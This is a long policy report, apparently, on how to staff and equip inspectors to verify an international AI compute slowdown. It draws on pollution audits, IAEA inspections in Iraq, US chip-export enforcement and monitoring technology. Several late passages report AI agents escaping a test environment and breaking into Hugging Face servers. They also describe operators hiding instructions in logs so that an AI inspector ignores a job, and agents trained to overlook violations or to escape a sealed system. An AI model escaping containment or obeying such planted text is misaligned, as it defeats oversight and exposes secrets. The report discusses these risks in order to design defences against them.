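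The second trial concerned auditors' honesty. High-pollution plants in Gujarat had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the board. The auditors were well qualified on paper, since each four-person team needed degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and had to renew its certificate every two years. But plants could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, often less than the cost of taking the measurements.

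Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers randomly assigned the auditors and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

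Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant meeting the standard. The new system reduced these false readings by 80%. Pollution fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants improved most. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that they already knew how to measure pollution. The changes all took effect together, so it isn't known how much each contributed.

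Both trials offer lessons for treaty negotiators. A fixed number of random visits is easy to write into a treaty and hard for a host to call biased, but visits are more effective if someone has worked out where violations are likely. The Gujarat board already knew its plants. A new compute inspectorate would know its data centres much less well, so its first directors should be careful about cutting analysts to pay for inspectors. They would still want some random visits, because violators may hide at sites that look innocent.

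The second trial is most relevant to an agreement that lets AI companies choose and pay their own auditors. The Gujarat results strongly support paying auditors from a common fund and repeating some of their work. In the 240-inspector case, repeating 20% of the 800 annual visits would require 160 more visits and 48 more inspectors. Having a second team re-analyse the records would be cheaper.

Neither trial tested skill by comparing expert inspectors with novices. The board could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, so plants had good reason to fear an honest report. An international inspectorate couldn't do that to the United States or China, which, unlike the factories in Gujarat, also have intelligence services that could help them deceive inspectors.

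### What the IAEA missed in Iraq

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors went to the Tuwaitha nuclear centre near Baghdad about twice a year and found all the declared reactor fuel in place. Meanwhile, thousands of Iraqis were working on a secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb, some of them in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

The inspectors had little authority to look for the secret programme. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, routine inspectors could go only to agreed points in declared facilities. The agency could request a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never demanded one at an undeclared site. It also had no satellites of its own, and governments did not routinely give it intelligence. Doubling the number of inspectors without expanding their rights would only have meant more frequent checks of the same declared fuel.

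More frequent visits might have helped against another Iraqi plan. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to extract the highly enriched uranium from its declared fuel for a single bomb. Inspectors accounted for the fuel again that November. Iraq hoped to finish before they could raise the alarm, but the war interrupted the work.

When the war ended, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in Iraq. Within about three months, they had photographed trucks carrying parts of calutrons, large electromagnetic machines for separating uranium, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Once they had access, they also needed expertise. The first inspectors to visit a huge plant at Tarmiya could not tell what it was for. Specialists familiar with the calutrons the United States had used in the Second World War helped identify the Iraqi ones.

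Western intelligence agencies also failed to recognise the calutron programme before the war, although they had many more analysts than the IAEA. Experts generally assumed that a country seeking a bomb would choose a newer method that used less electricity, and more analysts with the same assumption would not have corrected the error. An AI inspectorate could make a similar mistake by assuming that no developer would train a model on old or inefficient chips.

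The IAEA's methods were partly to blame too. Iraq had secretly made a few grams of plutonium using a reactor and laboratories that the inspectors visited. Analyzing dust from these sites might have exposed the work, but at the time inspectors mostly checked accounts and did not routinely collect samples. They did collect samples in North Korea in 1992, and laboratory analysis indicated that the country had separated plutonium more times than it had declared. North Korea then refused to let inspectors visit two suspected waste sites.

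The IAEA therefore missed what it did in Iraq mostly because its authority was limited. Limited skill explains some of the failure, and the number of inspectors explains very little. In 1997, the agency's board approved an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access and lets them collect environmental samples, though each state decides whether to join. A compute agreement that allowed inspectors only into declared data centres would restrict them much as the inspectors at Tuwaitha were restricted.

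### How the United States checks chip exports

The closest existing equivalent to a compute inspectorate is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls on AI chips. BIS licenses exports, investigates smugglers and sends officers abroad on end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that a buyer is genuine and has the goods. But it enforces US law rather than a treaty, and China opposes the controls.

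BIS has fewer than 200 special agents, about a dozen of them overseas, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026). RedState is a conservative outlet, and the article relays reporting by The Atlantic and CBS News. The number of export control officers abroad is less clear. There were 12 in June 2025, and BIS wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that the 2027 budget request gives a starting figure of 25, which may include officers who joined after June 2025 or posts that are still vacant.

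| | Current level | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Special agents | Fewer than 200 | 290 more |
| Export control officers abroad | 12 in 2025, 25 in the latest request | More than 65 |
| Enforcement analysts | No figure | 57 more |
| Engineers to testify in prosecutions | No figure | 38 more |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |

The budget figures are from Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* (2026), a summary of testimony by Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. Kessler told Congress that his investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle. He was asking for money, so he had a reason to emphasise the shortage. In his opening statement, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), he blamed earlier failures on weak penalties and officials who approved licences too readily, which are failures of policy.

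Money has also been a constraint. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requested $303 million and 830 positions in its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). The White House's 2027 request is for $450 million, which it describes as $215 million more than Congress provided for 2026. This implies that Congress provided about $235 million for 2026, nearly $70 million less than BIS requested.

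### Checks made and checks forgotten

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Officers stationed abroad did about 1,620 of these (88%). If there were 12 to 25 officers, each averaged 65 to 135 checks, or roughly 1.5 to 3.5 working days per check, including travel and paperwork. That could be enough time to find a server and read its serial number, but it is far less than the 30 person-days assumed earlier for a visit that also checks workloads. If 25 officers made only these longer visits, they could visit about 46 sites four times a year.

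BIS checks a tiny share of the goods that go to China. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 174 checks after shipment in fiscal year 2024, compared with 1,786,369 exports to China and Hong Kong, or about one in 10,000. The export total covers goods of every kind, most much less sensitive than AI chips.

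If smugglers had diverted 1,000 of those exports and BIS had chosen its checks at random, it would have had about a 9% chance of checking at least one diverted export. Doubling the checks would have raised the chance to about 18%. But if good analysis had made BIS ten times as likely to check a diverted export as an ordinary one, the original 174 checks would have had a 62% chance of including at least one. In its May 2026 audit of controls on Russia and Belarus, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found weaknesses in how BIS selected high-risk shipments, so better selection might improve results more cheaply than hiring more officers.

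Inspectors' access to China also improved. BIS made 62 checks in China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2022 and 238 in fiscal 2023. In October 2022, it had announced that it would restrict trade with companies whose governments prevented timely checks, and Chinese officials became more cooperative. China also lifted its pandemic restrictions that winter. The nearly fourfold increase suggests that access had limited the number of checks more than staffing had.

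BIS also mishandled some of the checks it had approved. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that 99 of the 642 checks for China and Hong Kong between 2020 and 2024 were still open long after they should have been closed. Officers had never carried out 23 of these, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, staff had not put Chinese companies with unsatisfactory results on a watch list, and in five they had not opened a preliminary investigation.

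The inspector general blamed weak supervision. The case-management software could not flag overdue checks, so supervisors had to look through the records one at a time, and managers learned of the problem only from the auditors. Overwork may have contributed, but the auditors did not identify a staff shortage as the cause. Hiring more officers would have given the same supervisors more results to review.

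The evidence of a problem with planning and skills is more direct. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, recommended better workforce planning at BIS. In a separate review of firearms exports, GAO found that staff from another Commerce agency did some of BIS's checks, and that BIS could not be sure they were qualified or impartial. Officials trained to promote American exports might be reluctant to upset a customer. That review did not cover chips, but BIS would face the same risk if it borrowed staff to inspect data centres.

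BIS has also lost up to 50 skilled employees in 18 months, including experts on semiconductors and enforcement, according to former officials' estimates reported by RedState. It had also assigned three or four agents at a time to guard the Commerce Secretary. That is only about 2% of its agents, so the departures probably did more harm than the guard duty, but nobody has shown that either caused BIS to miss a particular shipment.

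### Two smuggling cases

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) jointly led the investigation behind the largest chip-smuggling prosecution so far. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of its servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. BIS presents the case as a success, but if the charges are true, investigators found the scheme only after it had grown very large. At 2025 prices, $2.5 billion would buy up to 80,000 H100s, more than enough to exceed every training limit that the MIRI draft proposes.

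It isn't clear whether more staff would have caught the alleged smugglers sooner. The number of officers in Southeast Asia may have mattered, but so may false paperwork or a lack of cooperation from local authorities. A prosecution shows that BIS eventually had enough evidence, but gives little indication of when it could first have noticed the alleged smuggling.

Politics seems to have mattered more than staffing in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the US government suspected of diverting chips to China. Commerce says it started investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. BIS did not put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies, until 23 November 2026. RedState reports that four other departments and offices had supported the listing, and that Treasury Secretary Bessent said the decision was up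 to Commerce. A former official described "an inexplicable refusal" to use Commerce's powers. Since officials already knew about the company, a shortage of inspectors does not explain why they took so long to act.

The government also chooses which exports to allow. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China and Macau, and began reviewing applications case by case under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Any computing power China gains as a result comes from a policy choice rather than a failure of enforcement, although case-by-case review gives licensing staff more work.

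### The November 2026 rule

Until recently, a Chinese company could often rent advanced chips in a foreign data centre without breaking US export rules. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation told Hindustan Times that the US Commerce Department had considered regulating remote computing in the mid-2000s, but its lawyers concluded that it lacked the authority. He also cited a White House statement that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand. As in Iraq, extra inspectors would have achieved little without the legal power to act.

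BIS claimed that power in a rule that took effect on 19 November. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company based in China or another restricted country. The rule also covers chips already installed in a foreign data centre if the centre later starts providing that much computing to such a company.

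Officials calculate a chip's processing performance by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its processing performance is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s, the figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At half their rated speed, 750 H100s would take about a month to perform 10²⁴ operations.

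The rule counts data centres together if they share computing resources or workloads. A Chinese developer might rent 700 H100s at each of ten sites, through ten different companies, and claim that the sites are unrelated. To disprove this, BIS would need investigators who can trace the companies' owners and engineers who can recognise a single training run across ten sites. These skills are much rarer than the ability to check whether servers arrived at the right address.

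Companies will do some of the verification work. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm Katten, explains that if a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. Suppliers therefore have a strong reason to ask. Fedasiuk thinks this need not cost data centres much, because they should already know who their customers are. BIS still has to find data centres that lie, and Fedasiuk expects the rule's effect to depend on enforcement.

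The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies there are exempt but must send monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that most shipments to the United Arab Emirates now need a licence. BIS staff will have to read the reports and consider the applications. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) says officials will judge the applications for data centres case by case, which usually takes more expertise than applying a fixed rule.

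BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, only two days longer than in 2024. Miller & Chevalier (2026), a law firm, also reports slower licensing, and attributes it to staff turnover and a long government shutdown, among other causes. At the 2025 rate, about 5,200 applications are waiting at any time. If, for illustration, the new rule added 3,000 applications a year and BIS could not speed up its processing, the average wait would grow to about 98 days after a year, longer than the 90-day benchmark set by law. Complicated data-centre applications could slow the others down even more.

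Data centres that already serve restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, so the first deadline is 17 February 2027. At the average processing time, they would have to apply by about 17 December. In late November, Congress was still considering the request for 290 more agents, so BIS will have to handle the first applications with roughly the staff it has now.

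## Can monitoring technology and AI systems stand in for human inspectors?

If qualified inspectors are scarce, sensors and AI systems could perhaps do some of their work. Supporters of an agreement disagree about how much of this technology must exist first. Some think human inspectors with enough access could verify a slowdown today. Others think no government would grant that much access, so engineers must first build instruments that can check a computation without revealing it.

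### The case for sending people now

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes **whole-lab inspection**, in which the United States and China would place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would see about as much as a company's head of security does. They would enter offices and data centres, question employees, and have read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use.

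Companies already keep most of the records that inspectors would need. According to AI Frontiers, most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes, and they constantly save logs of the jobs on their chips. An inspector who noticed a suspicious job could read its code and talk to the engineer who started it, rather than guess its purpose from a power reading. In the earlier example of forty linked experiments, reading the research plan might settle the question in an afternoon.

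Placing inspectors inside a company would make cheating harder. A state might fool a sensor with a sophisticated attack, such as using a laser to flip bits inside a chip. To fool the inspectors as well, it would have to keep hundreds of employees' messages, code and answers consistent with the lie for months.

Inspectors inside a company could enforce rules that are very hard to check from outside. For example, they could limit how long AI agents work unsupervised, or allow training that makes a model harder to misuse while forbidding training that makes it much more capable. AI Frontiers proposes looking for hidden projects by tracking chips and studying satellite images, as other proposals do. It argues that inspections inside companies could support a slowdown for many years while engineers develop better instruments.

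### The case for building instruments first

An inspector who has read a company's code can't forget it, so governments that regard frontier AI as a matter of national security may prefer no agreement to one that lets a rival's experts read everything. They might still accept a device that checks one agreed fact, such as whether a set of chips did any training last week. Amodo uses the term "structured transparency" for letting outsiders check a narrow set of claims while the model, the training data and the customers' data stay hidden. According to *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, the Berkeley workshop similarly aimed to detect dishonesty from outside without leaking sensitive data.

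*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's website, describes a detailed design in which network taps at the data centre send the verifier only hashes of the traffic, and the operator keeps the traffic itself. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to load the matching data into a sealed computer system in its own building. That system checks the data against the rules and releases only an answer in an agreed format.

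Random checks also keep the workload manageable, even though a large operator may handle billions of requests a day. If 3,000 randomly chosen requests all pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of requests broke the rules, however many the operator handled.

Another reason to start with engineering is that it takes time. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the US government to speed up work on verification so that countries that distrust each other could make an agreement if they needed one. If engineers started only after a crisis, the political will for an agreement might be gone before the instruments worked.

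### Who would the inspectors be?

AI Frontiers does not estimate how many inspectors each company would need. Suppose a company has 1,500 researchers and engineers who each start ten jobs a day. At 15 minutes per job, reading all 15,000 daily jobs would take about 470 inspectors. If software selected 1% of the jobs for a human to read, five inspectors could do it. Even the plan that relies on people therefore needs AI systems to keep the number of inspectors manageable. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors could direct AI agents, either the company's own or trusted outside ones, to search the records.

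Besides people to read jobs, the inspectorate might want one person for every 50 company staff to follow their research, which adds 30. Keeping two inspectors on duty around the clock at each of five data centres would add 50, and interviewers, interpreters, lawyers and security staff perhaps 15. Including those who read jobs, that makes 100 inspectors for one company. If each country had five such companies, each government would have to send 500 people, about 175 of them with a background in frontier AI. All these inputs are guesses, but 175 is more than four times the 40 engineers that the United States might recruit on the earlier assumptions.

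The obvious American candidates work for small organisations. ChinaTalk's September podcast episode *ModelTalk* covered who should get access to AI companies' internal messages, and its summary mentions the "monopoly on trust" of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, and the idea of jury duty for AI researchers. METR has relevant experience. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated and published a long report. But they were investigating a known incident at an American company. Inspectors in Hangzhou would be searching Chinese records for something that might not exist, at a company whose government might be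 helping it to hide things.

### Do the secrets leak anyway?

Inspectors would learn how a company trains its models, which ideas failed, and who its customers are. The code could also show them where the company's security is weak. But AI Frontiers argues that rivals can already get most of this information, because employees change jobs, publish research and describe breakthroughs on internal chat systems, and spies can bribe insiders or break into networks.

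American AI advances seem to leak to China only partially. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow closely. Following closely therefore saves China about seven months, some of which it gains without theft, by training on the outputs of American models and reading published research. Whole-lab inspection could give away much of the lead that the United States still has.

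Evidence of leaks may also make politicians want to stop them. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of American models. He says nobody in Congress likes this, and that a law could require companies to fix their security before training more powerful models. A senator who had voted for such a law would find it hard to let Chinese inspectors read the code.

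Secrets learned through inspections would be less useful during a slowdown, because neither country could use them to train at full speed while inspectors were watching. But both sides would keep what they had learned if the agreement ended, and it might not last. The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement after less than three years. American companies would probably reveal more, since they are ahead. Chinese companies would also have reason to refuse inspections, because American inspectors would see which chips they used and might work out where they had bought them.

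AI Frontiers points out that Russian and American inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. This is a good precedent for giving a rival's inspectors limited access, but not full access. Inspectors often saw warheads only under covers, which let them count the warheads without learning how they worked.

A government would probably accept whole-lab inspection only if it feared uncontrolled AI more than losing its lead. That could happen after a disaster, which is roughly what AI Frontiers predicts. Until then, governments can more easily use the method within their own countries, where the inspectors don't work for a rival state.

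### How ready are the instruments?

In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed verification at an event run by two nonprofits, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. FAR.AI's summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), describes many of the methods as not yet ready to use at scale. The table combines this summary with Amodo's account and the system overview.

| Method | What it could show | State in 2026 | Main difficulty |
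|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing (security features inside chips) | Which program and model a chip is running | On sale in some chips | Users must trust the chip-maker, and physical attacks may defeat it |
| Zero-knowledge proofs (mathematical proofs that hide the data behind them) | That a declared model produced a given output | Working for smaller models | Much slower than the computation itself |
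| Recomputation | That declared work produced the declared result | Prototypes for inference, and a pilot on one rack | Training is harder to repeat exactly |
| Network taps | What data went in and out | Common in finance and telecoms, but not built for rival states | Each side may tamper with them |
| Power and other physical sensors | The broad type of work | Early experiments | Coarse results |
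| Memory challenges | That a machine holds only the declared data | Proposals and early research | Most versions need a probe close to the memory |

Some slow methods may already be useful for random checks. The system overview uses a measurement in which one chip took about 13 minutes to prove a single request to a fairly small model. At that rate, a chip can produce about 108 proofs a day. At a data centre with 200,000 chips, 100 chips could prove enough requests each day to show, with 95% confidence, that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many chips for the same number of proofs. These checks cover only the requests that the taps recorded, so inspectors would still have to look for hidden chips and cables.

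Verification methods are most advanced for inference, partly because companies themselves want to confirm that nobody has tampered with the models they run. Anthropic has promised to build a prototype that can link an output to a particular model. A compute agreement would mostly need to verify training, but methods for that are less developed, and the workshop listed them as a direction for future research.

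### Who builds, certifies and repairs them?

Neither side could safely rely on a complicated device that the other had built. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering the impurities in its silicon. The circuit keeps its normal layout, so even an electron microscope is unlikely to reveal the sabotage. According to the system overview, nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

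The system overview therefore has each side use its own processors and check the other's results. Both sides need to examine only simple optical parts, such as a splitter that sends the same light down two cables. Technicians can remove one of these parts without warning and send it to a laboratory. Each government would need engineers who could build its own secure processors and specialists who could take the shared parts apart.

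The instruments would also need guarding and repair. The system overview assumes that cameras, sensors or even vetted guards would protect them, because nobody can yet make a device that reliably reveals tampering by a powerful state. If 200 sites had 100 taps each and 2% of the taps failed every year, technicians would have to replace 400 taps a year, more than one a day. Both sides would want to watch each replacement, since it would be a good chance to install an altered device.

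### Fewer people on site, more analysts behind them

In the treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, inspectors from international institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. An institution can spread the cost of cameras and data links across many countries and keep them running for decades.

The IAEA uses cameras but still sends inspectors on frequent visits. The comparison is also less encouraging for a first agreement between the United States and China, because pairs of states have made little use of shared monitoring. They have relied more on their own satellites and signals intelligence, which also need many analysts.

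For an AI treaty with many members, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a monitoring network that collects data on electricity, chip exports and cloud services. An anomaly would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to make an accusation. They argue that states have avoided formal challenges when the suspect had a powerful protector. But someone would have to decide what counted as an anomaly. If each of 200 sites triggered one inspection a month, inspectors would make 2,400 extra visits a year, three times the 800 routine visits assumed earlier.

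Alarms could also cancel out the savings in staff. The modest inspectorate described earlier had 240 inspectors, plus 41 analysts who dealt with one alarm per site per day. If instruments let it halve its visits, it would need 120 fewer inspectors. If they also raised four alarms per site per day, it would need about 125 more analysts. The inspectorate would then have roughly as many staff as before, but they would be harder to recruit, because most of the new analysts would have to be AI engineers, compared with only about 40 of the 120 inspectors no longer needed.

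### Auditing how companies use their chips

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes combining company records with outside auditors. AI companies would regularly report what share of their compute goes into making AI more capable, and governments or companies could then cap that share. In the paper's example, a cap reduces the share from 66% to 20%, and much of the freed compute goes to serving customers.

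The company logs every job, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long. For research jobs, it also records the code and data. AI systems and people then sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities, and the company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit. Every two weeks or so, it publishes the totals, an estimate of the error, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that it classified as not improving capabilities. The company picks these projects at random, with larger ones more likely to be chosen.

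An independent auditor then checks the report. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides the audit into two tasks, confirming that the visible chips did what the company claims and confirming that the company isn't also using hidden chips. The first task needs people who understand AI research, and the second needs people who can trace purchases, count hardware and read contracts with cloud providers.

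The 30 projects would be a fairly good check on large misstatements. If 10% of the compute that a company called harmless was really for capabilities, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including some of it. If the share was 2%, the chance would be 45% in one report and 91% over four. But the auditor would also have to recognise a misleading description, and many projects improve both safety and capabilities. Dean and Larsen count mixed projects as capabilities work, but admit there are many edge cases.

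They think the basic method would not withstand strong pressure to cheat, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. Nobody has tested this figure. In a blog post with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the start of very rapid AI self-improvement by a year. If the error is six percentage points of a company's compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, which would probably shorten the delay.

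An error of that size would be much worse under a FLOP threshold. For a company with a million H100s, 6% is 60,000 chips, which at half their rated speed could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in just over nine hours. The audit could show broadly where a company's effort goes, but it couldn't rule out a single forbidden run.

Auditors in different countries would also have to count compute the same way. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn that technical ambiguities create loopholes, and they propose seven principles for common standards. If American and Chinese auditors used different rates to convert Huawei chips into H100 equivalents, they could disagree about whether the same company had exceeded its cap.

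Negotiators could choose rules that are easier to audit. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to devote a minimum share of their compute, such as 25%, to safety research, and to publish the results and most of the code. An auditor would then check mainly that the company had published the work, without deciding whether it was really about safety. Companies would have little reason to disguise capabilities research as safety research, because competitors could copy what they published. But companies might also avoid safety research that would reveal how their best models work.

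### AI systems as inspectors' assistants

Current AI systems can read logs and code far faster than people can, but it is harder to know what they miss. Suppose 15 of the 15,000 daily jobs in the earlier example are forbidden. A system that catches 90% of the forbidden jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the permitted ones would raise about 163 flags a day, about 150 of them false alarms. Five people could review them. If the system wrongly flagged 5% of permitted jobs, it would raise about 760 flags a day, and the inspectorate would need 24 reviewers. An operator who wanted to cheat could make permitted jobs look suspicious until the reviewers stopped taking the flags seriously.

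The operator also writes many of the records that the AI system reads, so it could hide text in a log instructing the system to ignore a particular job. AI Frontiers recommends using AI agents to search company records, but it also lists the lack of a reliable defence against jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards) among the main unsolved problems in AI safety.

The United States and China would then have to agree on whose model to use. A company's own agents would be convenient, but the company could train them to overlook certain jobs, much as the factories in Gujarat paid for favourable reports. Each government would have similar doubts about a model from the other's country. A neutral model would be hard to find because capital, computing power and talent are concentrated in those two countries, as Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Broadband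 Breakfast. Publishing a model's weights would let both sides test it, but nobody can yet prove from the weights that the model has no hidden behaviour.

The most practical approach may be for each side to run its own model on the same records, inside the sealed system. The models could return only a suspicious job's number and the rule it might have broken, and people would review any job on which the models disagreed. Two models trained on similar data might still miss the same violations. The models would also need tight restrictions on what they could do, as the Hugging Face incident showed. An AI inspector that escaped from the sealed system could take company and government secrets with it.

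Inspectors would need money to read all these records. Frazier warns of a "tokenocracy", in which only people with access to enough computing power can hold AI companies to account. If each job produced 200,000 tokens of code and logs, and reading a million tokens cost $5, reading one company's records once would cost about $5.5 million a year. Reading two companies' records would cost more than CAISI's regular budget of $10 million.

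People would still have to interview staff, examine the equipment and plant fake violations to test the AI systems. They would also have to decide what a failed check meant. According to the system overview, a hash may fail to match because someone cheated, a cosmic ray changed one bit in a chip's memory, or the checking software produced an error. Before relying on the system, engineers from both countries would need to run it on known work for long enough to learn which errors were normal. Their governments would also have to agree on how much more data an operator must reveal after a failed check, and who would examine it.

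## How long does it take to build the expertise, and what can be done before a treaty?

Seismologists from rival states spent twenty years designing and testing a network to detect nuclear explosions, and for most of that time their governments were not negotiating a ban. When treaty talks began in 1994, the methods were largely ready, and there were people who understood them. States could prepare for a compute agreement in the same way, though they probably have much less time.

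### The Group of Scientific Experts

Experts on seismic monitoring met in Geneva in July 1973, as they had several times before. Two young Swedish defence researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, left convinced that occasional meetings would never produce anything definite. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts that they proposed a standing group with a clear mandate from governments. In July 1976 the forum now called the Conference on Disarmament created the Group of Scientific Experts to specify a monitoring system, including the stations, the communications between them and the data analysis centres. Governments would still decide whether to ban nuclear tests.

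Experts from 27 states attended at least one of the first four sessions. The Soviet Union and most of its allies missed the first session but soon joined, and by 1986 a Chinese expert was attending. Members met in Geneva for a week or two at a time and did most of the work at their own institutes.

They divided the data into two levels. Level I consisted of basic measurements of each signal, such as its arrival time, strength and frequency. Level II was the full recording, which a centre would request only for interesting events. At first, analysts read the traces by eye and sent the measurements by telex over the World Meteorological Organization's network.

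The Group held its first worldwide test in 1984, eight years after it started. According to *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment*, the American report on the test, 37 countries sent data, and centres in Washington, Moscow and Stockholm analysed it.

The second test, in 1991, was more ambitious because it included full recordings. The Group told the Conference on Disarmament (1991) that 34 countries had supplied data from 60 stations for 42 days. It had built up to this slowly, with a one-week trial in 24 countries the previous autumn, which it reported to the Conference at the time. More than 100 people worked at the national centres, or about three per country. Some countries ran a centre for a newcomer.

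About a fifth of the signal reports arrived late, and analysts could match fewer than half of all the reports to an event. Some of the four international centres struggled to answer requests, partly because they had too few staff. Only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins had been reported by all four. After fifteen years, the Group had still not studied how to tell an explosion from an earthquake, the problem that had divided governments since 1958.

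But nobody had accused anyone of cheating, so the Group could fix what had failed. For the third test, it replaced the four centres with one in Arlington, Virginia. Mykkeltveit and Baadshaug (1996) explain in *Norway's NDC* that the Group decided on this test in 1993 partly to give the treaty negotiators timely technical information. Full-scale operation began in January 1995, and more than 50 countries took part. Scientists from many of them came to Arlington to help develop and run the centre, which also trained analysts and engineers. Console writes that many of these people later worked on the treaty's permanent monitoring system.

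Governments adopted the test-ban treaty in September 1996. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna write in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that the negotiators drew heavily on the Group's results and members. The new treaty organisation, the CTBTO, says that Dahlman, who had chaired the Group since the early 1980s, then led its working group on verification until 2006. All these accounts come from people or bodies with a stake in the Group's reputation. Still, the scientists of 1958 had relied largely on a single underground explosion, while the Group could tell negotiators what had happened when dozens of countries ran the system for weeks.

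Ringdal and colleagues describe a "window of political opportunity" that opened after the Cold War ended. The Group did not create the political will for a treaty. Its technical work also continued after 1996, and by late 2021 the organisation had certified 303 of the 337 planned facilities.

In 1985 the Norwegian institute NORSAR invited the whole Conference on Disarmament to see its seismic stations, and 84 people from 41 countries came. This let the diplomats who would later negotiate the test-ban treaty see what the instruments did. After the treaty was signed, the Norwegian government reduced NORSAR's funding for many years. It has only recently restored the budget to its 1999 level in real terms, which let the institute recruit a new generation of staff. Governments would have the same problem if they funded AI verification after a scare and lost interest two years later, but the engineers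 could find better-paid work much faster than seismologists can.

### Rehearsing the inspection of warheads

The Group's members could share nearly all their data because records of earthquakes were not secret. Verifying nuclear warheads is a closer comparison to verifying AI models, since inspectors have to confirm something about an object they are not allowed to examine.

Britain and Norway began working on how to verify the dismantlement of nuclear weapons in 2007. Britain has nuclear weapons and Norway does not, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help Norway learn how to make them. They swapped roles for their main exercise, held in Norway in June 2009. Norwegians played the hosts, from a fictional nuclear state called Torland, and British specialists played inspectors from Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons. The inspectors followed a mock bomb through its dismantlement,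 using seals, records and radiation measurements to confirm that nobody had switched or removed anything. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, so there was no weapon design to protect.

The teams also tested an information barrier, similar in purpose to Brookhaven's CIVET, that engineers from both countries had designed together. Britain hosted a second exercise in 2010, on managing inspectors' access to a high-security site. The partners had taken about two years to prepare the first large exercise, and they were still refining their methods in 2015, when they reported to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

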